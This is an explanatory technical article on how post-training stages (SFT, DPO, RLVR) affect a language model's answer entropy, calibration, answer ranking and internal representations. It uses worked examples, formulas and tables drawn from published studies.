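# Does Post-Training Change a Language Model's Calibration or Its Underlying Representations?

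## What post-training could change: confidence, answers or representations

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of text. This pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents but little else. Post-training is the further training that turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Researchers disagree about how deeply post-training changes the model.

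Suppose we ask a base model which of these rivers is the longest: (A) the Rhine, (B) the Danube, (C) the Volga or (D) the Elbe. It might give the Volga a probability of 50%, the Danube 25%, the Rhine 15% and the Elbe 10%. After post-training, the model might give the Volga 93%. These hypothetical figures illustrate the pattern at issue here, in which probability is spread over several options before post-training and concentrated on one afterward.

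Post-training may have only sharpened a preference that was already there, since the Volga led from the start. It may also change which answer leads on other questions, even if it didn't on this one. Or the network may now represent something different about rivers. Anyone who wants the base model's uncertainty can recover it with some arithmetic on the assistant's output if post-training only sharpened the probabilities. If it changed the ranking, they have to look inside the network or go back to the base model.

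### From base model to assistant

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published a full post-training recipe for the Llama 3.1 base models in *Tülu 3*, including the data and code. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that score well on a learned model of human ratings. DPO needs only an ordinary cross-entropy loss.

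The recipe ends with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term Lambert and colleagues introduced. The model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems, and receives a reward only when an automatic check confirms its answer.

Lambert and colleagues also released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after every stage. The stages affected benchmark scores differently. On their largest model, the score on the mathematics benchmark MATH fell from 63.4 after SFT to 59.9 after DPO, then rose to 67.3 after RLVR. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, nearly all of the gain came during DPO (30.4 to 49.8), and RLVR added less than two points. Comparing only the base model with the final assistant would show just the combined effect of these stages.

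Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) went further in *Olmo 3* and released checkpoints from pretraining onward. From one base model they trained a reasoning model and a conversational model, both through SFT, DPO and RLVR, and a third variant through RLVR alone. Researchers can use that variant to study reinforcement learning without a stage of imitating assistants just before it. Late in base training, however, Ettinger and colleagues mixed in instruction data and worked-out chains of reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Because such a base model has already been trained on a fair amount of assistant-style text, comparing it with its post-trained versions can understate the effect of that text.

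### Reading an answer distribution

To get from next-token probabilities to probabilities over answers, researchers usually print the options with letters and look at the token that follows "Answer:". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that this format matters a great deal. Without visible options, the probability of a correct answer leaks away into paraphrases: "Washington" competes with "George Washington, the first US president". With letters, each option is a single token, and the answer distribution is

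$$p_i = \frac{P(\text{letter}_i)}{\sum_j P(\text{letter}_j)}.$$

Normalized figures may cover only a small part of a base model's behavior, because the model may put most of its probability on tokens that don't answer the question, such as the start of another question. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had models judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text, and excluded from the statistical comparisons any condition where the two answer words together received less than 30% of the probability. Laubrock also added up the probabilities of each answer word's spellings with and without a leading space, and averaged over both orders of the options because the order alone often decided the answer.

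The other way is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears, treating different wordings of the same answer as one. This suits open-ended questions and models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It is imprecise for small probabilities, because an option with a probability of 0.15% appears in only about one in seven batches of a hundred samples. We can therefore use sampling to find the most likely answer, but we learn little about the order of the unlikely ones.

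### Entropy, confidence and calibration

Answer entropy measures how spread out the answer distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Answer entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and 2 bits when four options are equally likely. The base model's distribution over the rivers has an entropy of 1.74 bits. Token entropy applies the same formula to the next-token distribution, usually averaged over a whole response, and it can change while answer entropy stays the same. A response full of stock phrases has low token entropy even if the model is evenly split between two choices for the one token that carries the answer.

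Confidence here means the probability of the leading answer. (A model can also put its confidence into words, "I am 80% sure", and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that the two need not agree.) Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p,$$

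where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted answer, $Y$ the right one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of the answers with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Calibration is a property of many answers together. One answer to one question about rivers cannot be well or badly calibrated.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

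$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model answers 20 questions. On ten of them its confidence is 0.9 and seven answers are right; on the other ten its confidence is 0.6 and five are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0.1, and each bin holds half the questions, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. If another model gets the same twelve questions right but has a confidence of 0.6 on all twenty, its ECE is zero, even though its confidence can't distinguish the eight wrong answers from the right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out this problem and note that binning also affects ECE. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so ECE figures from different papers are not strictly comparable.

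Published calibration figures are also scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model releases and found no calibration results in any of them. They cite the earlier GPT-4 report, which showed how RLHF affected calibration, as an exception.

### Temperature and Platt scaling

The network's last step turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit $z_i$ by the same positive number $T$ first:

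$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

This is the same as raising each probability to the power $\beta = 1/T$ and normalizing again. With $T = 1/4$, the river probabilities of 50, 25, 15 and 10% become 93.3, 5.8, 0.8 and 0.1%. The entropy drops from 1.74 to 0.40 bits, and the order of the answers doesn't change. So, at least on this question, adjusting a single number can turn the base model's distribution into something like the assistant's.

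The same rescaling can also repair calibration. Guo and colleagues fitted $T$ on held-out labeled examples and cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any of its answers. Bad calibration is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost information, because the information may be intact and only the scale wrong.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that entropy falls steadily as temperature falls, at a rate that depends on the variance of the logits:

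$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\text{Var}(z),$$

with entropy in natural-log units. They also proved that, among linear adjustments of the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that leaves the top answer alone for every possible input. If a richer linear map from base logits to assistant logits fits better than any single temperature, that map is one that can change answers.

Their guarantees hold for one choice among fixed options. Language models apply temperature token by token, and the entropy of the whole output can rise as the temperature falls. In Mattei and Loureiro's toy model of two binary tokens, the first token is 1 with probability 0.51. The second token is close to a coin flip after a 1 and almost certain after a 0. Lowering the temperature makes an initial 1 more likely, so the second token is more often close to a coin flip. From $\beta = 2$ to $\beta = 10$, the entropy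 of the pair rises from about 1.52 to 1.55 bits. The effect is small, but it means that rescaling token probabilities is not necessarily the same as rescaling answer probabilities. For a one-letter answer read directly after the question, the two are the same.

Yes/no judgments allow one more adjustment. Let $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of "yes". Platt scaling is an affine map on the log-odds,

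$$q = \sigma(az + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

and temperature scaling is the special case $b = 0$, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. The slope $a$ sharpens or flattens, and the shift $b$ pushes every case toward one answer. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1.5$, a statement at log-odds −0.4 (a 40% chance of "yes") moves to 67% and flips. A statement at −1 (27%) moves to 38% and does not. The one that was ahead is still ahead.

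### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists who study human judgment with signal detection theory call these two aspects sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is how well a graded score separates true cases from false ones. The criterion is the threshold the score must reach for the answer to be "yes".

Suppose a model judges statements as true or false, and the log-odds of "true" serve as its score. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5. Laubrock converts it into the index $d'$:

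$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.76 gives a $d'$ of 1, and an AUC below 0.5 gives a negative $d'$. The criterion comes from the hit rate $H$ ("true" to true statements) and the false-alarm rate $F$ ("true" to false ones):

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right].$$

A model that answers "true" to 84% of true statements and 50% of false ones has $c = -0.5$. If the rates were 50% and 16%, the model would answer "true" much less often, and $c$ would be +0.5. Discrimination would be the same in both cases, with a $d'$ of 1 in the standard model with two normal distributions of equal width. Accuracy on a balanced set would also be the same, at 67%.

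AUC can also score confidence itself, by measuring how often a right answer is given higher confidence than a wrong one. Used this way, AUC behaves differently under temperature.

### Four possible changes

| Change | What must move | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Entropy and confidence, wherever the options are not all level | Order of options within a question, top answer, accuracy; AUC of a yes/no score |
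| Shifted criterion | Log-odds of every case, by the same amount | Order of the cases, and so AUC and $d'$ |
| Reordering | Order of options within a question, or of cases in a yes/no task, beyond what a uniform shift explains | Nothing |
| Changed representation | Internal activations, in what they encode or how | Nothing in the answers has to move |

Rescaling makes the most exact prediction: every log-ratio between two options must grow by the same factor. At $T = 1/4$, the Volga's lead over the Danube grows from 2:1 to 16:1, and the Danube's lead over the Elbe from 2.5:1 to 39:1. An assistant that gives the Volga 93% but ranks the Elbe second does not fit this prediction, even though its top answer is the expected one.

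Changing the temperature preserves the order of options within a question, but with more than two options it can change the order of confidence between questions. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50, 48, 1 and 1% to the options on one question and 45, 19, 18 and 18% on another. It is more confident on the first. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing them puts the leading options at 54% and 92%, so the model is now more confident on the second. A change in the AUC for separating right from wrong answers therefore doesn't prove that post-training did more than rescale confidence. For a yes/no score, applying the same increasing map to every case, such as Platt scaling with a positive slope, leaves the AUC unchanged. If each case had its own temperature, the order across cases could change.

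In multiple choice, a bias toward the letter A is like a shifted criterion. It adds a constant to A's logit on every question, which can change the top answer without changing how the model processes the content. Shuffling the options reveals the bias.

A change that fits neither a scale nor a shift is a reordering. Entropy cannot detect reordering. If the assistant gave the Danube 93.3% and the Volga 5.8%, the entropy would still be 0.40 bits. A change in the AUC of a yes/no score does show that cases have been reordered. Laubrock stresses the extreme case, in which sensitivity falls below chance. A bias toward one answer cannot make false cases score above true ones, because it moves all cases together. An unchanged AUC does not rule out reordering, since true statements can change order among themselves without affecting it.

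A model's answer depends on a representation, the information about the input in its internal activations, and on a readout, the computation that turns this information into an answer. Post-training could change how a model ranks statements by changing either one. Suppose the base model ranks true statements above false ones and the post-trained model does not. The post-trained model's activations may no longer separate the two, or they may separate them as well as before while later computation uses that information differently. The answer probabilities are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which part changed.

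Researchers therefore train a probe, a simple classifier, to decode truth from each checkpoint's activations. If the probes are equally accurate but the models' answers are not, post-training may have changed the readout, meaning how the model turns its representations into answers. Equal probe accuracy doesn't prove this, because post-training could have rearranged the representations and left truth just as decodable. Laubrock also trains a probe on one checkpoint and applies it to the other, which shows whether the same direction in activation space still separates the classes.

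The word "represents" also needs a careful definition. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites results that a transformer's real-valued internal states always preserve all information about the input. Taken literally, this means post-training cannot remove information about the text, but it can change how easily a simple decoder, or the rest of the network, can extract it.

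### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name "superficial alignment hypothesis" to the view that post-training changes little of substance. The hypothesis holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which formats to use with users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 curated examples, with no reinforcement learning, and had crowd workers compare its responses with those of other systems on 300 prompts. The workers rated its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

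A thousand examples cannot carry much knowledge, so most of the model's knowledge must have come from pretraining. This inference seems sound, but it concerns what light post-training can achieve, and developers of commercial assistants post-train their models more heavily. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) raises much the same objection, that such experiments show superficial methods work up to a point but leave open how much of ordinary post-training is superficial.

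In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-chat respond to 1,000 queries and checked where the base model ranked each token of the responses by probability. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% among its top three. The exceptions were mostly words of style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot".

This test compares how the models rank tokens, and it found little reordering. But the base model was given the assistant's own preceding words at each step, and once a response has begun "Thank you for asking! The", much of the assistant's influence is already in the text. The count also weights all positions equally, even though a single token is the entire answer to a multiple-choice question. Finally, ranks don't measure how sharp the probability distribution is, so the result is equally compatible with a large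 rescaling and with none.

Reasoning has been the main challenge to the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that gains in style and format level off after about 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more examples. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) attributes form to SFT and improved reasoning to reinforcement learning. Its experiments used a one-billion-parameter base model, so extending this account to larger models is conjecture.

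Vergara-Browne and colleagues think the dispute has lasted partly because "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never defined. They propose instead to measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. In their experiments on mathematics, translation and instruction following, base models could reach strong scores, but reaching their best scores typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-trained models reached the same scores with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. On that evidence, post-training makes existing abilities much easier to use. The measure can't distinguish whether the programs are shorter because of a new representation or a new readout.

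## What the training objectives predict

Every training stage scores only a model's outputs, not its internal activations. We can therefore use the objectives to work out which answer distribution each stage pushes the model toward, and whether that distribution rescales the base model's answer probabilities or changes their order, but not how the network represents anything.

### Why log loss favors calibrated answers

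Pretraining minimizes log loss, also called cross-entropy. For each token of training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Suppose four answers follow a certain kind of question with frequencies $q_i$, and the model gives them probabilities $p_i$. Its average loss is

$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

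The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $p$ is from $q$ and is zero only when they are equal. Training can't change the entropy $H(q)$, so the loss is lowest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

If a model is right on only 60% of the questions on which it has 70% confidence, lowering its confidence to 60% on all of them would reduce its loss by $0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$ nats per question (nats are the natural-log counterpart of bits). Pretraining should produce an improvement this simple. If it produces all such improvements, the model is calibrated without being trained specifically for calibration.

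### Calibration over meanings

The argument is straightforward when the answer is one token. For free text it is much less obvious, because the loss applies to tokens and we care about what the whole response means. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended it to that case. They start with a function $B$ that sorts responses into classes, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all land in one class. The probability of class $k$ for a question $x$ is the total over its wordings $z$:

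$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

Let $k^*$ be the most probable class and $y$ the reference answer. The model is $B$-confidence-calibrated if

$$\Pr\left[B_x(y) = k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*) = v\right] = v \quad \text{for every confidence } v.$$

This is the usual definition of calibration, applied after merging. $B$ can be any sorting rule, and a model may be calibrated under one rule but not another.

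Nakkiran and colleagues then consider a family of small changes to the model. Each change multiplies the probability of every response in the leading class by $e^{\tau(v)}$ and renormalizes, where $v$ is the model's confidence and $\tau$ is any function with values between −1 and 1. For example, one change lowers confidence to 60% whenever it is 70%. They prove that a model is $B$-confidence-calibrated exactly when no change in this family lowers its expected log loss, a condition they call local loss optimality.

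The proof is short. As we begin to apply a change, the loss moves at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tau(v)\,\bigl(v - \mathbb{1}\{\text{leading class is right}\}\bigr)\right].$$

This is zero for every $\tau$ only if accuracy equals confidence at every confidence level. Because log loss is convex in the logits, a change to them that doesn't reduce the loss when small won't reduce it when made larger.

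The theorem leaves open whether real models are locally loss-optimal. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining removes any flaw the network could easily learn to correct, which they support with proofs of weaker statements. The correction has to be easy for a network that writes one token at a time. They show that it amounts to multiplying each candidate token's probability by

$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g,$$

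and renormalizing, where $g$ is the probability that a response continuing from that token will end up in the leading class.

Suppose a model answers "Paris" 70% of the time and should do so 60% of the time, which requires $e^\tau = 0.64$. If the answer starts with "Paris", $g = 1$ and the factor is 0.64. If it starts with "Rome", $g = 0$ and the factor is 1. Starting with "It's" doesn't change the probability of "Paris", so $g$ is still 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. To get the 0.75 right, the network must be able to compute how likely it is to name Paris before it has named any city, but it doesn't need to know which city is correct.

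Base models should be calibrated on questions where they can predict their own answer before they start writing. Calibration should fail when a model reasons in writing before it answers (chain of thought), because on a hard problem it can't predict what answer the reasoning will reach. The theory doesn't predict whether models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR are calibrated. DPO uses a cross-entropy loss, but that loss scores predictions of which response a rater prefers, so it isn't a proper score for the responses themselves.

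"Right" here means in agreement with the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions, because the training data often disagrees with the answer key.

### Tests on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). Each prompt included five worked examples showing the model whether to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought. They sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured calibration with SmoothECE, a variant of ECE that uses a smoothed average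 instead of bins.

| Model | Answer style | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Word or phrase; full sentence | Low error in nearly every experiment, on all four datasets |
| Base | Chain of thought (math only) | High error, underconfident |
| Post-trained | Word or phrase; full sentence | High error in many experiments, usually overconfident |
| Post-trained | Chain of thought (math only) | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

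Base models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as the large ones, and calibration error did not fall as accuracy rose. This fits the theory, which requires a model to predict its own answers but does not require it to be good at the task.

On GSM8K, the underconfident base models' most common final answer was almost always right, but it often received only a weak plurality of the samples. If the most common answer is always right and receives 60% of the samples, the calibration error is 0.40. The spread of the base model's answers then overstates its chance of error, and some sharpening would improve its calibration.

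Nakkiran and colleagues tested the "can predict its own answer" condition directly by training small add-on sets of weights (LoRA adapters) for five Qwen2.5 base models. Each adapter had to output the model's distribution over final answers immediately, given only the question. The models whose adapters did this well were also well calibrated. However, among the 15 combinations of model and answer style, the poor performers were the chain-of-thought cases and one 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between chain of thought and the other answer styles, and is weaker evidence about differences among direct answers.

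They also compared Mistral-7B with two versions of it, one trained with SFT and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. We would expect this if the loss function affects calibration more than assistant training as such, but the comparison covers only one lineage.

### Proper scores and linear rewards

SFT uses the same log loss as pretraining on different text. Its target is the distribution of answers in the demonstrations, which may be sharper or flatter than the base model's and may rank the answers differently. The loss therefore allows SFT to do more than rescale the base model's probabilities. SFT should keep a model calibrated on new questions like those in the demonstrations, provided that training stops before held-out loss begins to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that image classifiers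 are often overconfident because practitioners train past that point. Several passes over a small SFT dataset could plausibly have the same effect.

RLVR favors always giving the answer most likely to be right, even when this makes the model's probabilities miscalibrated. For example, a model might be unable to tell apart a large group of questions on which option A is right 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the expected reward is $\sum_i q_i p_i$, where $q_i$ is the model's probability of giving answer $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability that $i$ is right. This is linear in the model's probabilities. The calibrated distribution (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) gets an expected reward of 0.30, while always answering A gets 0.40. Under log loss, always answering A would give an infinite expected loss, because it assigns zero probability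 to answers that are right 60% of the time.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, state that a strictly proper score favors the full distribution of people's choices, whereas a linear reward favors the most common choice. They trained two small Qwen models to predict how people answer survey questions, and measured the distance from the human distribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. On the OpinionQA survey, the larger model's divergence was 0.060 before this training. SFT reduced it to 0.036, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, raised it to 0.182 when the reward was for exact matches. On all three of their text benchmarks, both models were further from the human answers after GRPO than with no training.

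PRDO, another method in the same comparison, uses reinforcement learning but rewards the log score, and it also reached 0.036. The damage therefore seems to come from the linear reward rather than from reinforcement learning.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning. With reward $r$ and penalty strength $\beta$, training maximizes

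$$J(p) = \sum_i p_i r_i - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, derive the optimum by moving the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(p) = -\beta \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p_{\text{ref},i}\, e^{r_i/\beta}}.$$

Let $Z = \sum_i p_{\text{ref},i}\, e^{r_i/\beta}$, and define the distribution

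$$p^*_i = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref},i}\, e^{r_i/\beta}.$$

Then $J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. Only the divergence depends on $p$, and it is smallest at $p = p^*$, so $J$ is largest there. This optimum is the reference distribution with each answer weighted by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and the result normalized. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that, for finite rewards and $\beta > 0$, the optimum is unique and gives some probability to every answer that the reference model allows.

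Whether this is a rescaling depends on the reward. If the reward is $c$ times the log-probability under the reference model, then

$$p^*_i \propto p_{\text{ref},i}\, e^{(c/\beta)\log p_{\text{ref},i}} = p_{\text{ref},i}^{\,1 + c/\beta},$$

which is exactly a change of temperature. Take reference probabilities of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), with an entropy of 1.28 nats, and compare this reward with one that favors only the third option:

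| Reward | Optimum | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) | 1.28 |
| Log-probability, $c/\beta = 1$ | (0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03) | 1.08 |
| Third option only, $r/\beta = 2$ | (0.18, 0.13, 0.65, 0.04) | 0.99 |

Squaring the probabilities leaves the first option ahead, whereas rewarding the third option puts it far in front. Entropy falls in both cases, and we can't tell from the size of the drop which change took place. When $r/\beta$ is about 1.74, the third option leads and the entropy is 1.08 nats, the same as after squaring. When $r/\beta = 0.8$, the third option leads with 36%, but the entropy is 1.28 nats, its original value.

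Measuring calibration wouldn't answer the question either, because rescaling alone can make a model miscalibrated. If the reference model was calibrated, squaring its probabilities raises its confidence on such questions from 40% to 53%, while its accuracy stays at 40%.

### Which rewards rescale and which reorder

Some training methods reward confidence itself. Jiao and colleagues analyze a reward for low entropy in the model's output, averaged over a response of $L$ tokens. If $L\beta > 1$, the optimum is $p_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power $L\beta/(L\beta - 1)$. At $L\beta = 2$, the exponent is 2, so $p_{\text{ref}}$ is again squared.

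However, the exponent applies to whole responses, so the order of answers can change when responses with the same meaning are grouped. Suppose one answer has 60% of the probability, divided equally among three wordings, and another has 40% in a single wording. Squaring these probabilities gives 0.04 for each of the three wordings and 0.16 for the single one. After normalization, the second answer leads with 57%, even though the ranking of individual responses is unchanged.

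Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) found a related problem in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* when they compared a reward for likelihood with a reward for correctness. Short responses tend to be more likely than long ones, so a model trained for likelihood drifts toward very short responses. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 63.5% at its best checkpoint under the likelihood reward, then fell to 19.6%. With the correctness reward it reached 66.9% and stayed there. On harder competition problems with a newer model, the correctness reward also beat every form of sharpening they tried. All their models had already been through post-training, so the results concern further sharpening of an assistant.

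Preference training can sharpen a model's distribution and reorder its responses at the same time. Under the standard model of human comparisons, the odds that a rater prefers one response to another are $e^{\Delta r}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. If 70% of raters prefer response A, $\Delta r$ is about 0.85. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum multiplies the reference odds of A over B by 7/3. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800, which turns a moderate majority among raters into near certainty in the model. DPO has the same optimum because Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from the formula for $p^*$.

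A reward for correctness is harder to classify, because the model can't see the answer key on a new question. Suppose that, on the questions the model can't tell apart, the reference model's probabilities for all four options match how often each is right. (This is a stronger condition than the calibration of the leading answer, which Nakkiran and colleagues tested.) Each option's expected reward is then its own probability, and the optimum is proportional to $p_i e^{p_i/\beta}$. For $\beta = 0.1$, this is (0.74, 0.20, 0.05, 0.01). The options keep their order, as they would under rescaling, but no single temperature fits, because the log-ratio of the first option to the second grows by a factor of 4.5 and that of the third to the fourth by 2.4.

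Where the reference model has already used all the information it can, RLVR should sharpen its distribution over answers without changing their order. Training can change the order only if it teaches the network to distinguish questions it had treated alike or corrects a bias in the reference probabilities. One way to check for reordering is to fit a temperature to real pairs of models.

### Why common settings produce a single peak

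GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined what the optimum looks like at the settings developers use. Taking the ratio of two responses $a$ and $b$ cancels $Z$:

$$\log\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.001$, reportedly a common value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring response by $e^{100}$, more than $10^{43}$. Nearly all the probability therefore goes to the highest-scoring response, even when its advantage is small.

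If two responses have equal rewards, the last term vanishes and the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. RLVR typically gives every correct response the same reward, so a correct solution that was a thousand times less likely than another correct solution before training is still a thousand times less likely at the optimum.

GX-Chen and colleagues count both cases as collapse, because they call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability. But unequal rewards can overturn the reference model's ranking, while equal rewards preserve its ranking of the correct responses and only reduce the probability of wrong ones.

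Between these extremes, $\beta$ determines whether reward or prior probability has more influence. In one of their simulations, a response with reward 0.75 had a reference log-probability of −4.05, and one with reward 1.0 had −5.95. According to the formula, the two responses are equally likely at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.132$. As expected, the higher-reward response became the more likely of the two when they lowered $\beta$ from 0.15 to 0.10.

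A more familiar explanation attributes collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that SFT minimizes the divergence from the data to the model, which encourages the model to cover every peak, while reinforcement learning minimizes it in the reverse direction, which allows the model to settle on one. GX-Chen and colleagues object that this intuition comes from models too simple to match their target. A flexible enough model can match the target in either direction, so its number of peaks depends on how many the target has. To give the target more peaks, they raise the rewards of good but unlikely responses just enough to offset their lower probability under the reference model.

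A real network may not reach its target, though, and training can then narrow the distribution further than the formula implies. For a reward of 1 or 0, the ideal result as $\beta$ shrinks is the reference model with its wrong responses filtered out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if the network can't represent that filtered distribution, a small $\beta$ favors raising the share of correct responses, even if the model then concentrates on a few of them.

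Many developers drop the KL penalty. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that any distribution over correct responses is then optimal, including one that always gives the same response. Which of these distributions the model reaches depends on the path training takes, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the maximization of expected reward itself. In the simplest case, with one logit per answer, gradient ascent changes logit $i$ in proportion to $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the current average reward. If two correct answers have probabilities of 40% and 20%, the logit of the more likely one rises twice as fast. The ratio of their probabilities keeps growing as long as the model still makes mistakes, even though both answers earn the same reward.

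## How answer entropy changes from stage to stage

SFT, DPO and RLVR can all narrow a model's answers, but we can't tell from their training objectives how much each stage does so. Several researchers have measured this on models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. They usually find that the assistant's answers vary much less than the base model's, but they disagree about whether SFT or DPO reduces the variety more.

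### One-word answers

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each prompt has many valid answers, and Parikh could compare the one-word replies by exact match. The models converged heavily, and 95% of their answers to the tree prompt were "oak".

Parikh then sampled 20 answers per prompt from each checkpoint of several open pipelines and measured their average surprisal, $-\log_2 q(a)$. Here $q(a)$ is the share of the 105 models' answers that match answer $a$, with a small correction for answers that no other model gave. For OLMo 3.1 32B, average surprisal fell from 5.88 bits at the base model to 2.44 after SFT, 2.18 after DPO and 2.15 after reinforcement learning.

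Unlike entropy, surprisal measures how far a model's answers are from those of other models. A model that always answered "larch" would have zero entropy but high surprisal. Surprisal is a cross-entropy, so subtracting the checkpoint's own answer entropy, which Parikh also reports, gives the KL divergence of its answers from the other models' answers. All figures are in bits.

| Pipeline | Stage | Surprisal | Answer entropy | Divergence |
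|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Base | 5.88 | 3.19 | 2.69 |
| | SFT | 2.44 | 1.35 | 1.09 |
| | DPO | 2.18 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| | RL | 2.15 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Base | 5.82 | 3.04 | 2.78 |
| | SFT | 3.74 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| | DPO | 3.36 | 1.49 | 1.87 |
| | RL | 3.26 | 1.43 | 1.83 |
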